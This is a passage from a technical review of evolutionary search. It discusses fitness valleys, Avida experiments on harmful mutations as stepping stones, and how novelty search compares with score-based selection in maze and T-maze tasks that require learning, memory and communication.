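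Small populations cross by another route. In a population of 50, the harmful intermediate sometimes takes over by chance, and the second mutation can then arise at any time. With the same rates as before, Weissman and colleagues' formula for this case gives a wait of about 45,000 generations, slightly less than for a population of 1,000. The wait is longest between these two sizes. In a population of about 110, takeover by chance and tunnelling are equally likely, and the wait is more than 200,000 generations.

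Dividing a population can therefore help. Bitbol and Schwab (2014) found in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* that, under the best conditions, a divided population crosses a fitness valley as fast as its fastest group. In the example, the fastest of twenty isolated groups of 50 would cross in roughly 3,000 generations. The gain depends on the groups being small enough for chance to outweigh selection.

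Non-genetic differences in fitness can also help a population cross a fitness valley. *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* describes a model in which genetically identical individuals differ in fitness. If the differences last for several generations, they weaken selection against intermediates and speed up the crossing. A robot's lucky score in a single test would not have this effect, because its offspring are tested again.

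### Harmful mutations in digital organisms

Two sets of experiments tested whether evolution uses harmful steps. Both used Avida, software in which small self-copying programs compete for processing time. These digital organisms earn extra processing time by performing logic functions on binary numbers, and the extra time lets them copy themselves faster. Selection in Avida is milder than truncation because a slow organism can still reproduce until a neighbour's offspring overwrites it.

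In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started 50 populations of 3,600 organisms from an ancestor that could copy itself but perform no logic functions. They rewarded nine functions, with the largest reward for EQU, which compares two binary strings and marks the positions where they agree. EQU evolved in 23 populations.

In one of these populations, Lenski and colleagues traced all 111 steps from the ancestor to the first organism with EQU. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. Fifteen of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3% and may have spread only because beneficial mutations followed them. But the last step before EQU cut fitness by more than half, because it destroyed a simpler function. Only two organisms ever had that genotype, and the next mutation in the line produced EQU. When the researchers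 reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so the step had been necessary in that genome. The step just before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 populations, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it.

This shows that a harmful step can lead to a complex ability, but not that populations would have done worse without such steps. Covert tested that in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (2010) by blocking harmful mutations. The program measured the fitness of each mutated offspring before letting it into the population. If the mutation was harmful, the program either undid it or replaced it with a random mutation of a permitted kind. Replacement kept the number of mutations the same but made lethal ones more common, so Covert also ran a version that excluded lethal mutations. In each version, 50 populations of up to 10,000 organisms evolved for about 45,000 generations.

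In all five versions without harmful mutations, the populations ended with significantly lower fitness than the controls. A few populations still matched the best controls, so routes without harmful steps existed, but populations found them less often. When Covert also blocked neutral mutations, the populations barely adapted.

Harmful mutations that later became useful were very rare. In a later account of the work, Covert counted 36 harmful mutations across the 50 control populations that had become beneficial through a later mutation, and only 11 of these were necessary for further evolution. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) report in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* that the benefit of harmful mutations shrank or vanished when they raised or lowered the mutation rate substantially, but persisted under sexual recombination.

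Selection therefore makes low-scoring steps unlikely but not impossible. The odds depend on how much a small shortfall in score reduces the chance of reproducing, the size and structure of the population, the mutation rate, and how many low-scoring steps come in a row. In Lenski and colleagues' experiments, rewards for intermediate steps mattered even more. When only EQU earned a reward, none of 50 populations evolved it, although they tried nearly twice as many genotypes as the populations with all nine rewards. But no particular intermediate was essential. When the researchers withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

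## Novelty search: selecting for new behaviour instead of score

Rewarding intermediate steps worked in Avida, but few people writing a fitness function for the T-maze would think to reward a reversed learner. Novelty search would reward it just for behaving differently from earlier controllers. Lehman and Stanley introduced the method in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) and tested it further in a 2011 paper.

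### The algorithm

Novelty search keeps the usual cycle of evaluation, selection and mutation, replacing only the score. The program runs each controller and records a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises what the robot did. For a robot in a maze, the list might be the two coordinates of its final position.

The program then measures how unusual that behaviour is by taking its mean distance to the *k* most similar behaviours:

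$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here *x* is the controller, μᵢ is its *i*-th nearest neighbour, and dist is the experimenter's chosen measure of the difference between two descriptors. The neighbours come from the current population and an archive of past behaviours. A high value of ρ means few controllers have done anything similar.

A controller enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold. Without the archive, a behaviour that disappeared from the population could later count as new again. Lehman and Stanley set *k* to 15 and started the threshold at 3. They lowered the threshold by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and raised it by 20% whenever more than four controllers entered in that time. Every controller also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its novelty.

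The most novel controllers then reproduce, just as the highest scorers would in an ordinary run. Their advantage is temporary, because a behaviour stops being novel once many controllers share it. Finally, the program checks whether any controller has reached the goal and stops the search if one has. This check has no effect on which controllers reproduce.

### The reversed learner under novelty search

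A small hypothetical T-maze shows how this changes what happens to the reversed learner. Each robot runs eight trials, with the large reward on the left for the first four and on the right for the last four. The descriptor lists the outcomes, 1 for a large reward and 0 for a small one, and the distance between two robots is the number of trials on which their outcomes differ. As before, the large reward is worth 1 point and the small one 0.2, and both learners turn left on the first trial.

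Suppose the whole population always turns left, except for one mutant. The mutant's nearest neighbours are all left-turners, so its novelty is its distance from them.

| Controller | Outcomes | Score | Novelty as a lone mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | 1111 0000 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Always turns right | 0000 1111 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Reversed learner | 1000 1000 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Full learner | 1111 0111 | 7.2 | 3 |

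Selection by score would discard the reversed learner, which scores 1.6 points less than its neighbours, but novelty search ranks it above every left-turner. Once reversed learners become common, their nearest neighbours are one another and their novelty falls to zero. If a mutation then turns one of them into a full learner, the new robot differs from the left-turners on three trials and from the reversed learners on seven, so it too will be selected.

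Of the three mutants, the full learner has the lowest novelty. The highest belongs to a robot that always turns right, which is no closer to learning. Novelty search does not select for learning, and it keeps the reversed learner only because its behaviour is new.

Novelty search also doesn't reward a change that leaves behaviour the same. If a mutation lets a network store a trace of the last reward but the trace doesn't yet affect the next turn, the robot's outcomes stay the same and its novelty is zero. Novelty search can therefore help a population through steps that lower the score, but like any other search, it relies on chance to get past steps that don't change behaviour. In the T-maze experiments in *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search* (Risi, Hughes and Stanley, 2010), novelty search did find potential stepping stones to learning that selection by score missed.

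### Dead ends close to the goal

Lehman and Stanley first tested the method on simulated robots that drove through a walled maze to a fixed goal. The robots did not need to learn during their lifetimes, so the experiment tested only whether the search could succeed despite a deceptive score.

Each robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that show the rough direction of the goal. Its network has two outputs, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. The robot has 400 time steps, and it succeeds if it ends within five units of the goal. In the score-based version, its fitness is 300 minus its final straight-line distance from the goal.

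The straight line to the goal passes through walls. Suppose a dead end stops 30 units from the goal, and the real route first leads to a point 120 units away. A robot stuck in the dead end scores 270, while one that has followed the first part of the real route scores 180, so selection keeps the stuck robot. The medium map has dead ends of this kind, but a robot can get past them by weaving part of the way along a harder path. On the hard map, the search has to pass through areas of much lower fitness to find a way to the goal.

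The descriptor for novelty search was the robot's final position, so both versions used the same information. The fitness-based version measured the distance from that position to the goal, while novelty search measured how far it was from other robots' final positions. A third version selected robots at random. All three used NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Each run had a population of 250 and a limit of 250,000 evaluations.

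| Map | Selection by | Runs solved, out of 40 | Mean evaluations to a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Distance to goal | 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Chance | 21 | not given |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Distance to goal | 3 | not given |
| Hard | Chance | 4 | not given |

On the medium map, distance to the goal was a useful guide. Selecting on it succeeded in every run, though more slowly than novelty search, while random selection succeeded in only about half. On the hard map, selecting on distance did no better than random selection. It failed there even though NEAT already protects variety to some extent by sorting networks into species and reducing the competition between them.

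Novelty search also found smaller networks. Its solutions to the medium map averaged about 25 connections, compared with about 67 for selection by distance. Lehman and Stanley suggest that score-based search may miss compact solutions because they lie behind deceptive parts of the fitness landscape.

They also point out that once novelty search has found a solution, it does not select for improvements to it. In a T-maze, for example, it would not favour a learner that never crashes over one that crashes now and then. They propose refining its best results with an ordinary score-based search, and later methods combine the two kinds of selection in other ways.

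### How much the descriptor gives away

The obvious objection to these results is that final position was a convenient descriptor. Success in the maze means ending at a particular place, and the program rewarded robots for ending in new places. Someone had to know that final position mattered and that, say, the number of turns did not.

Lehman and Stanley accept that the descriptor has to fit the task, and in 2011 they used the hard map to test how closely it had to fit. First they made it vaguer by dividing the maze into a grid and recording only the square where a robot stopped. They tried 24 grids, with 40 runs each, and only four of the 960 runs failed to find a solution within 500,000 evaluations. Even the worst grid, with 16 squares, needed only about three times as many evaluations as recording the exact position.

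Then they used the fitness score as the descriptor, so that a robot was novel if it ended at an unusual distance from the goal. This version solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs, which was better than ordinary selection by score (the paper gives three successes in one place and four in another) but far worse than the coarse grids. A grid groups only places that are close together, whereas the score groups all places at the same distance from the goal. A robot that has made progress along the real route can therefore get the same score as one in a dead end on the other side of the maze.

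Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, turned this observation into a more exact rule. They compare controllers by their prospects, meaning the probability that a controller's descendants will have a given fitness after a given number of mutations. A good descriptor should merge controllers with the same prospects, since exploring from both would be redundant, and separate controllers whose prospects differ.

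Kistemaker and Whiteson checked this on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, where a point had to move from one corner to the opposite one by small random mutations. The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so a point is as likely to reach the goal from any square as from its mirror image. When the descriptor was the exact position, the search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. When the descriptor treated mirror images as the same, the average fell to 27,427. They then treated squares as the same if they were mirror images across the other diagonal. This made the set of behaviours just as small, but it gave the goal corner the same description as the starting corner, and only six of 70 runs succeeded within two million evaluations.

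Nobody can calculate such prospects for a real robot, because that would require already knowing the fitness of all its possible descendants, which would make the search unnecessary. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem. But they defend novelty search as having one advantage, which is that the designer has to know which features of behaviour matter but not how they affect the score. To reward intermediate steps directly, a designer would need to know both.

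For the T-maze, this seems a fair defence. Seeing that the outcome of each trial matters takes much less insight than guessing that a robot which misses every large reward is worth keeping. But the details of the descriptor still matter. If the reward moved at a different time for each robot, two robots that always turn left would have different lists of outcomes, and one could look novel only because of its reward schedule. Recording turns instead of outcomes would give them identical lists. A learner's turns would still change with the schedule, so learners would look novel for longer than robots with a fixed habit.

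### Too many ways to be new

A second objection is that there may be so many possible behaviours that the search never reaches the useful ones. Lehman and Stanley answer that a task limits what a robot can do, and that many genomes produce the same behaviour. For example, all the one-weight controllers that turn left count as one behaviour. Lehman and Stanley add that NEAT starts with small networks, so the search tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones.

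Their 2011 experiments partly support this answer. They recorded a robot's position 200 times during its run instead of once at the end, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers. On the hard map, novelty search did about as well as before.

The hard map may have favoured this result, however. Kistemaker and Whiteson compared a descriptor of one position with one of eight positions in three mazes, with 70 runs for each. They also found no significant difference on the hard map, but the single position worked better on the medium map. A robot's earlier positions predicted its final position more closely on the hard map than on the medium one, so the extra numbers added little new information there. Extra numbers did much more harm in the artificial grid, where they could be completely irrelevant. When the descriptor included three irrelevant points alongside the relevant one, 29 of 70 runs failed.

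But in their third maze, shaped like a star, descriptors with eight positions worked much better than those with one. Many robots got stuck in its narrow corridors, ending in nearly the same place after taking different routes. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that the route affected what a robot's descendants could do, but they call the result puzzling. It still shows that the shortest descriptor isn't always best.

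Novelty search failed most clearly when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard map's outer walls. Robots could then drive out into empty space and stop somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this version in only five of 100 runs. Selection by distance solved it in two, which is not significantly different, so switching back to it would not have helped.

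A T-maze can have the same problem without any missing walls. Over 100 trials, a robot that turns at random differs from any other robot, and from its own previous lifetime, on about 50 outcomes on average. In the first maze from the worked example, a full learner differs from a left-turner on only 49 outcomes, and full learners that make the same first turn don't differ at all. If the descriptor lists every outcome, random turning may therefore still count as novel long after learning no longer does.

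One remedy is to restrict which behaviours can count as novel. In minimal criteria novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley later proposed, a controller that fails a basic requirement gets a novelty of zero. Kistemaker and Whiteson report that this can speed up the search by using knowledge of the task to shrink the set of behaviours. In the maze with missing walls, for example, the requirement might be to finish inside the maze.

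A poorly chosen requirement can bring deception back. In the eight-trial T-maze, a minimum score of 4 would give the reversed learner a novelty of zero and leave every fixed habit eligible. A rule against crashing would be safer, since the reversed learner doesn't crash. If no controller in the first generation meets the requirement, every controller has a novelty of zero and selection is random until one does meet it.

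The growing archive is a smaller problem. Each new behaviour must be compared with every entry, so the computation increases as the archive grows. Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 entries on the hard map, overwriting the oldest, and all 40 runs still solved the map at about the same speed. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen treat the archive as optional in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*.

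### Skills and evolvability

Lehman and Stanley claim that novelty search builds up skills as well as collecting behaviours, because new behaviour keeps requiring more skill. In a maze, for example, the first new behaviours are crashes into different walls. After those run out, a robot has to avoid walls to do anything new, and later it has to get through doorways.

Velez and Clune (2014) tested the claim in *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*. They took one controller that solved the hard map from each of 50 novelty search runs and moved them to a different maze more than twice as wide. Walls in the new maze blocked the old route, so a robot that had memorised it would soon crash. They compared these controllers with random networks, random networks with as many neurons as the evolved ones, and 50 solvers evolved by selection on distance to the goal.

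They measured how much of the new maze the robots covered and how far from the start they ended, first without further evolution and then over 50 generations of novelty search. Each population began as copies of a single controller. In a separate test, they placed a goal at each of 14 locations in turn and counted the evaluations novelty search needed to reach it.

Even before evolving further, the solvers from novelty search covered significantly more of the new maze than the random networks. Searches that started from these solvers also reached 10 of the 14 goals significantly faster than searches that started from the simple random networks. Extra neurons alone gave the random networks only a slight advantage. Velez and Clune conclude that novelty search produces general exploration skills.

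Solvers that had evolved under selection by distance did about as well, though, covering a similar area and reaching the goals in a similar number of evaluations. The skills may therefore come from solving the hard map, whatever the search method. Novelty search was much better at producing solvers, however. Velez and Clune needed 306 runs of the score-based search to collect 50 of them.

The skills were also easy to lose. After five generations of novelty search in the new maze, the robots ended closer to the start than they had at first. Velez and Clune explain that no robot had yet stopped in the areas near the start, so stopping there temporarily counted as new behaviour.

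Other researchers have asked whether novelty search increases evolvability, the ease of later evolution. *On the Benefits of Divergent Search for Evolved Representations* gives a reason to expect that it does. Selection by score ignores what a controller's descendants might become, but novelty search favours lineages that keep producing new behaviour, so it may indirectly favour genomes whose mutations tend to have new and useful effects.

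Shorten and Nitschke (2014), in *How Evolvable in Novelty Search?*, found the opposite. They evolved populations to solve relatively easy mazes, using either novelty search or selection for the objective. Once a population had produced a solution, they switched it to a more complex maze and continued evolution with either method. The populations that had started under novelty search were less evolvable than those that had started under selection for the objective.

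The two experiments are compatible. Velez and Clune's main result is that solvers from novelty search explore better than random networks, and Shorten and Nitschke's result does not challenge this. Both studies also compare novelty search with selection by score, and novelty search shows no clear difference in one and a disadvantage in the other. Neither study shows that novelty search leaves better material for later evolution than selection by score does.

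The disadvantage may come from which robots each study carried over to the second maze. Velez and Clune filled each new population with copies of a successful robot, while Shorten and Nitschke carried over the evolved population. Novelty search tends to spread a population over many behaviours, so most of those robots may have been poor at solving mazes when the first solution appeared. Shorten and Nitschke's first mazes were also easy, which probably made the score a better guide than it was on the hard map.

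## The T-maze experiments on learning, memory and communication

Unlike a T-maze with a moving reward, none of those mazes required a robot to learn during its lifetime. Researchers also tested novelty search in T-mazes, but several years earlier, selection by score had produced robots that learned in them, or did something very like it.

### Learners that evolved under selection by score

In 2003, Blynel, in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots*, used networks whose weights stay fixed for life. They can still remember, because every neuron has an internal state that changes gradually:

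$$\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}=\frac{1}{\tau_i}\left(-\gamma_i+\sum_j w_{ij}A_j+\sum_k w_{ik}I_k\right)$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the state of neuron *i*, $\tau_i$ is its time constant, $A_j$ is the output of neuron *j*, $I_k$ is the reading of sensor *k*, and the *w* terms are connection weights. A neuron with a small time constant follows its inputs almost at once, while one with a large time constant changes slowly and so keeps a trace of earlier inputs.

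Blynel's first task was simpler than a T-maze. The robot moved back and forth along a line with a reward zone at one end, and the zone switched ends after three of the six trials. When the score was the time spent in the reward zone, evolution again produced robots with a fixed habit, which collected reward at only one end. Blynel then subtracted from this score the difference between the times spent in the left and right zones. A robot with 100 time steps in one zone and none in the other now scored 100 − 100 = 0, while a robot with 60 in each scored 120. Average fitness over ten runs then reached a high, stable level after only about 40 generations.

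In the T-maze, each robot had four lifetimes of five trials. The reward was in the left arm for two lifetimes and in the right arm for the other two, and Blynel reset the neurons between lifetimes but not between trials. To prevent robots from earning the perfect score of 20 without memory, by searching both arms on every trial, Blynel allowed enough time to search the whole maze only on the first trial of each lifetime, which lasted 360 time steps. Later trials lasted 180 steps, and entering the wrong zone on one of them was fatal.

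Six of the ten runs produced a robot with a perfect score, and the other four reached about 16. A robot that searched the maze on each first trial and then always turned left would score 12, so even the four unsuccessful runs probably produced some memory. In one successful robot, Blynel traced the memory to a single neuron. The robot turned left at the junction if that neuron started the trial below −0.3 and right if it started above −0.1.

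This robot turned right by default and switched to the left arm if it found the reward there. It never had to switch back, because the reward didn't move until the next reset. The one-way switcher in the earlier worked example has about the same ability, and it scored higher than the habit and lower than the full learner. Blynel's result therefore doesn't show that selection by score can cross a fitness valley.

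A robot has more to do if the reward moves partway through its life. In 2008, Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues set this task in *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, using a single T-maze with 100 trials and a double T-maze with 200. The rewards had the same values and moved as often as in Soltoggio and Jones's maze, but the robots also had to return home each time. They lost 0.3 for failing to return and 0.4 for crashing.

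The trip home also makes a fixed habit harder to carry out. A robot that turns left on the way out must turn right on the way back, so one that can only turn left loses at least 0.3 on every trip. In the single maze, it averages at most 30 points, compared with 60 for a robot that always visits the same arm and gets home.

Soltoggio and colleagues compared networks with fixed weights, plastic networks, and plastic networks with modulatory neurons. In the modulatory networks, the change in a weight was

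$$\Delta w_{ji}=\tanh(m_i/2)\,\delta_{ji}$$

where $\delta_{ji}$ is the change given by the plasticity rule with the terms *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, and $m_i$ is the total signal that neuron *i* receives from modulatory neurons. In the ordinary plastic networks, the researchers held $m_i$ at 1, so every weight kept changing all the time.

They ran evolution 50 times for each kind of network and then tested the best robot from each run over 100 further lifetimes. Plastic networks did far better than fixed ones. In the single maze, evolved robots reached the best possible average of 98.8, the same as for the full learner in the worked example. Modulation helped only slightly there, but it helped considerably in the double maze, where modulatory networks came close to the maximum of 195.2.

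The fixed-weight networks did worse than Blynel's results might suggest. Their neurons had no slow internal state, so any memory had to circulate through feedback connections, and Soltoggio and colleagues found such solutions harder to evolve.

They also switched off modulation in successful networks. The robots still drove down corridors and turned at junctions without crashing more often, but most could turn in only one direction, and none could learn where the large reward was.

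A learner can solve the single maze without modulation. *Neural Plasticity and Minimal Topologies for Reward-based Learning* (Soltoggio, 2008) removed modulation and the constant *D*, then tested all seven combinations of the other three terms as plasticity rules, with 30 runs for each. When the robots did not have to return home, the four rules that included *C*, the term that depends only on the receiving neuron, solved the maze in most runs, and the three without it failed. When the robots did have to return, *C* worked reliably only in combination with at least one other term.

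Soltoggio attributes the failure of *A*, the Hebbian term, to the delay between the turn and the reward. After turning, the robot has to bring its output back towards zero to drive straight. By the time it reads the reward, the output no longer shows which way it turned, so the rule cannot associate the turn with the reward.

The successful networks were tiny, partly because neurons could be removed but not added in the second half of each run. With *A* and *C* available and no trip home, they averaged 1.03 neurons and 1.7 connections. A single neuron with two or three connections can vary the turn, sense the reward, store a trace and change the correct weight. Evolution may therefore need far fewer lucky mutations to produce a learner than the earlier argument suggests by treating these as separate parts.

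Risi and Stanley (2010), in *Indirectly Encoding Neural Plasticity as a Pattern of Local Rules*, also evolved T-maze learners with an ordinary score. Each controller had four lifetimes of 100 trials, and the maze counted as solved at 395 points. A full learner earns 98.8 points per lifetime on average, or 395.2 in total, so this threshold left almost no room for error. In populations of 500, their most general encoding of the learning rules solved the maze after 89 generations on average, and a simpler one after 141. A third version, with only the basic Hebbian rule, could not solve it.

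Selection by score can find learners in a T-maze, and none of these searches was especially large. Blynel's T-maze runs evaluated 40,000 controllers each, Soltoggio's minimal networks needed at most 300,000, and Risi and Stanley's two successful encodings took roughly 45,000 and 70,000 on average.

### Making the maze more deceptive

Risi and Stanley kept the ordinary performance score because they wanted to study encodings, but they acknowledged that novelty search significantly outperforms it in the T-maze. They cited a 2009 experiment in which Risi and colleagues compared the two methods in a T-maze with adjustable deception and attributed novelty search's advantage to the adaptive behaviour it fostered.

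An adjustable maze is useful because selection on the same task can favor the steps that lead to learning at one setting and reject them at another, depending largely on how long the reward stays away from the maze arm the robot usually visits.

The hesitant learner from the earlier example shows the effect. It always returns to the same side after a large reward, but after a small one it switches sides only one time in ten. Suppose again that a lifetime has 100 trials and that the large reward starts on the left, moves to the right for one stretch in the middle, and then moves back. The scores below are hypothetical expected values for robots that turn left on their first trial and never crash.

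| Trials with the large reward on the right | Always turns left | Hesitant learner | Full learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96 | 93.5 | 98.4 |
| 10 | 92 | 89.6 | 98.4 |
| 25 | 80 | 85.3 | 98.4 |
| 50 | 60 | 84.7 | 98.4 |

The full learner has the same score in every row, so the best solution stays the same, but the route to it depends on how long the reward is away. If the reward is away for 16 trials or fewer, the hesitant learner scores below the habit, and selection by score removes it. From 17 trials on, it scores above the habit, and ordinary selection can improve it step by step.

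In the 2008 experiments and in Risi and Stanley's, the reward stayed in one arm for about 50 trials at a time. A hesitant learner would beat the habit by more than 20 points under those conditions, which may be a large part of why selection by score worked. These successes therefore do not conflict with the 2009 result, since novelty search can be significantly better than selection by score in a deceptive maze, or even in an ordinary one, when both methods are useful.

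How a program selects parents could matter as well. In their 2008 experiments, Soltoggio and colleagues preserved diversity by selecting within small groups of neighbours, much as Soltoggio and Jones did. The 2017 review by Soltoggio and colleagues reports that such local selection works well for evolving plastic networks and suggests that low selection pressure might be crucial in deceptive environments. If so, any advantage of novelty search over a more aggressive score-based method could come partly from the greater diversity that novelty search maintains. Testing this would require running both local and more aggressive score-based selection on the same deceptive maze.

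In 2010, Risi and colleagues called learning to learn "highly deceptive", which seems too general given how much depends on the maze. They were more careful about the behaviours that only novelty search found, saying that these could "potentially" serve as stepping stones. A robot that seems to have half of a learning mechanism is a stepping stone only if learners descend from it, and researchers have to trace the ancestry of successful robots to find out whether they did.

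### Communication, memory and learning

Lehman and Miikkulainen traced such ancestries in their 2014 paper *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors*. They adapted the T-maze into three versions, each requiring a different ability. In all three, the program reset the network's activity before every trial, so a robot could not keep a neuron active from one trip to the next, as Blynel's robots did.

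In the communication version, the reward stayed in one arm for a series of trials and could move before the next series. At the end of a trial, the robot could send a signal, which the robot in the next trial received at the start. Robots that used the signal well would pass on which way to turn.

The memory version tested memory within a single trial. Before it could move, the robot received signal A or B and then signal X or Y. The reward was on the left if the signals were A and X, and on the right otherwise. The robot therefore had to combine the two signals and remember the result until it reached the junction.

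In the learning version, modulated plasticity rules could change the network's weights after each trial, and the changes lasted for the whole series. Of the three versions, this one is the closest to the experiments described above.

Selection by score usually produced robots that always turned left or always turned right, depending on where the reward had been more often and more recently. The 2025 neuroevolution textbook co-written by Miikkulainen reports that this approach had a success rate below 20%, while novelty search had success rates of about 79% for communication, 81% for memory and 57% for learning.

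The textbook describes these figures as percentages of trials, but they are almost certainly percentages of runs. If the reward is on each side equally often, a robot that always turns left finds it on half of its trials, so a fixed habit could not have a success rate below 20%. A learner that succeeded on 57% of trials would do only slightly better, which would hardly count as solving the maze. The paper's wording also fits percentages of runs, since it says that one kind of evolution "often converges" on simple behaviour and the other often evolves the desired abilities.

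Novelty search produced learners in a much larger share of runs than selection by score, though selection by score may have succeeded in up to one run in five. More than two in five novelty search runs produced no learner, and learning was the hardest of the three abilities for novelty search to evolve. These figures are also hard to compare with the earlier successes, because Soltoggio and colleagues warn that population size, the number of generations, the selection scheme and the mutation rate all affect how well their networks perform.

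### Why memory and communication are hard to evolve by score

Lehman and Miikkulainen attribute the failures of selection by score to the difficulty of accumulating structure that brings no immediate benefit. Strictly, this describes a flat region of the fitness landscape, where new structure leaves the score unchanged, rather than a valley, where it lowers the score. Simple arithmetic shows that the memory version of the task contains both.

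Suppose the four pairs of signals are equally common. A robot could base its turn on both signals, on one of them, or on neither.

| Policy | Correct after AX | Correct after AY | Correct after BX | Correct after BY | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | no | yes | yes | yes | 75% |
| Left after A, otherwise right | yes | no | yes | yes | 75% |
| Left after X, otherwise right | yes | yes | no | yes | 75% |
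| Left after B, otherwise right | no | yes | no | no | 25% |
| Left after Y, otherwise right | no | no | yes | no | 25% |
| Left after A and X, otherwise right | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

A robot that remembers one signal and responds to it helpfully scores no better than a robot that remembers nothing. If it responds unhelpfully, it loses two thirds of its score. Selection by score therefore neither favours nor penalises the second and third policies relative to the first. In practice, a newly evolved memory will probably also fail now and then or make the robot crash, which would make its score slightly lower than that of a robot without memory.

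Novelty search can distinguish these policies if the descriptor records which way the robot turns after each pair of signals. Turning left after A then counts as new behaviour, even though the score is unchanged. Novelty search would therefore guide evolution among policies with equal scores, whereas in the reversed-learner example its advantage was that it kept a robot that scored less.

(The table also gives another reason to doubt that the published percentages refer to trials. If the pairs were equally common, always turning right would be correct 75% of the time, and even always turning left would be correct 25% of the time. Neither is below 20%.)

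Evolving communication poses a similar problem. A robot that sends an accurate signal but ignores the one it receives scores the same as a robot with a fixed habit, and so does one that responds to a signal that never varies. A robot that signals the correct side but turns the opposite way when it receives that signal misses the reward on every trial after the first. This reversed communicator scores close to the minimum, even though changing the sign of one response could make it nearly perfect, as with the reversed learner.

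Partial solutions are more likely to be harmful in the learning task, because a robot that changes its weights in the wrong way can disrupt a behavior that already works. This may be why novelty search succeeded less often in that task, though the three tasks differ in other ways too, and learning may need more structure.

### Drops in score among the ancestors of successful robots

Lehman and Miikkulainen traced the ancestors of robots that succeeded under novelty search and found many drops in score. In the communication task, for example, one ancestor began going to the opposite arm when it received certain signals. This change lowered its score, but communication later developed from it.

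These lineages are stronger evidence than the behaviours identified in 2010 because they show that the low-scoring robots were ancestors of successful ones. In at least some cases, then, communication evolved through behaviour that selection by score would tend to remove.

Novelty search doesn't select for score, so a lineage's score can rise or fall freely whenever its behaviour is new. We would therefore expect many drops even if none of them had contributed anything. A drop may be a necessary step or a detour that the lineage later made up for, so the drops don't show that every route to learning includes one.

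The Avida researchers could test whether drops in fitness were necessary or incidental by reversing a harmful mutation or by blocking such mutations throughout evolution. A blocking experiment in the T-maze would run novelty search but reject every offspring that scored below its parent. If robots still learned to communicate about as often, the drops would have been incidental.

Another informative experiment would restart selection by score from successive ancestors in a successful lineage. If selection failed from the ancestor just before a drop in score but usually succeeded from the one just after, the drop would mark where the lineage left the trap. This would also help distinguish a fitness valley from a plateau, which a lineage can cross without any fall in score.

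### Independent evidence and later work

The experiments that compare novelty search with selection by score in T-mazes come from a small group of researchers. Lehman and Stanley invented novelty search. Stanley also co-authored both studies by Risi and colleagues, and Lehman was the first author of the 2014 paper. The 2017 review by Soltoggio and colleagues presents the deceptiveness of learning as established, but cites only these three papers for it, and Stanley and Risi are two of the review's three authors. This overlap doesn't make the findings wrong, but independent replication would support them more than another endorsement.

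The textbook also draws a stronger conclusion than the 2014 paper. The paper's abstract says that open-ended methods "may better recognize and reward" the necessary stepping stones. The textbook infers that ordinary score-based evolution is unlikely to discover cognitive behaviour and that novelty search, perhaps with related methods, is essential. The experiments of 2003 and 2008 contradict the textbook's conclusion, at least for learning and memory in simple mazes. Those mazes required a small network to make one or two choices, so the results don't show how either method would handle a much larger set of skills.

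The choice of descriptor is another reason for caution. Turns and rewards are the obvious things to record in a T-maze, but a less orderly task may have no obvious descriptor.

Later studies bear on parts of the argument but don't repeat the comparison. In *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), a different group, also started from the observation that evolution by score sometimes misses the highest peaks of the fitness landscape. They supplemented the score with measures of how a network processes information. Their work gives some independent support to the claim that selection by score can stall before it reaches a cognitive ability, but it doesn't support novelty search in particular.

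Yaman, Iacca and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Producing Synaptic Plasticity*, moved the search for novelty into the robot's lifetime. They evolved plasticity rules that make a network produce as many new behaviours as possible, in the hope that one will solve the task. In deceptive mazes where robots had to achieve subgoals, these rules produced many more new behaviours than random search. But random search is a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't show whether a score-based method would have done worse.

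Other researchers have continued to use scores for memory tasks. *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory* (2021) used a simulated robot in a maze with seven T-junctions and four rewards. The score increased each time the robot reached a reward it had not yet visited on that trial, and doors closed behind it to prevent backtracking. A robot that remembers only some of the places it has been can therefore score higher than one that keeps returning to the same place. In the AX task, by contrast, a robot gains nothing by remembering a single signal.

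The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a Harvard project that departs more radically from scoring by evolving populations of agents in virtual environments with no stated objective, only survival. Survival still selects strongly, however. If an agent with a fixed habit finds enough to live on and an agent that is halfway to learning does not, the second one dies out even without an explicit fitness function.

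## Keeping the score but changing the task, the encoding or the competition

Critics of novelty search can blame a poor fitness function, rather than objectives in general, for the success of fixed habits. A better function might lead the search uphill to learning, so researchers could keep selecting on the score.

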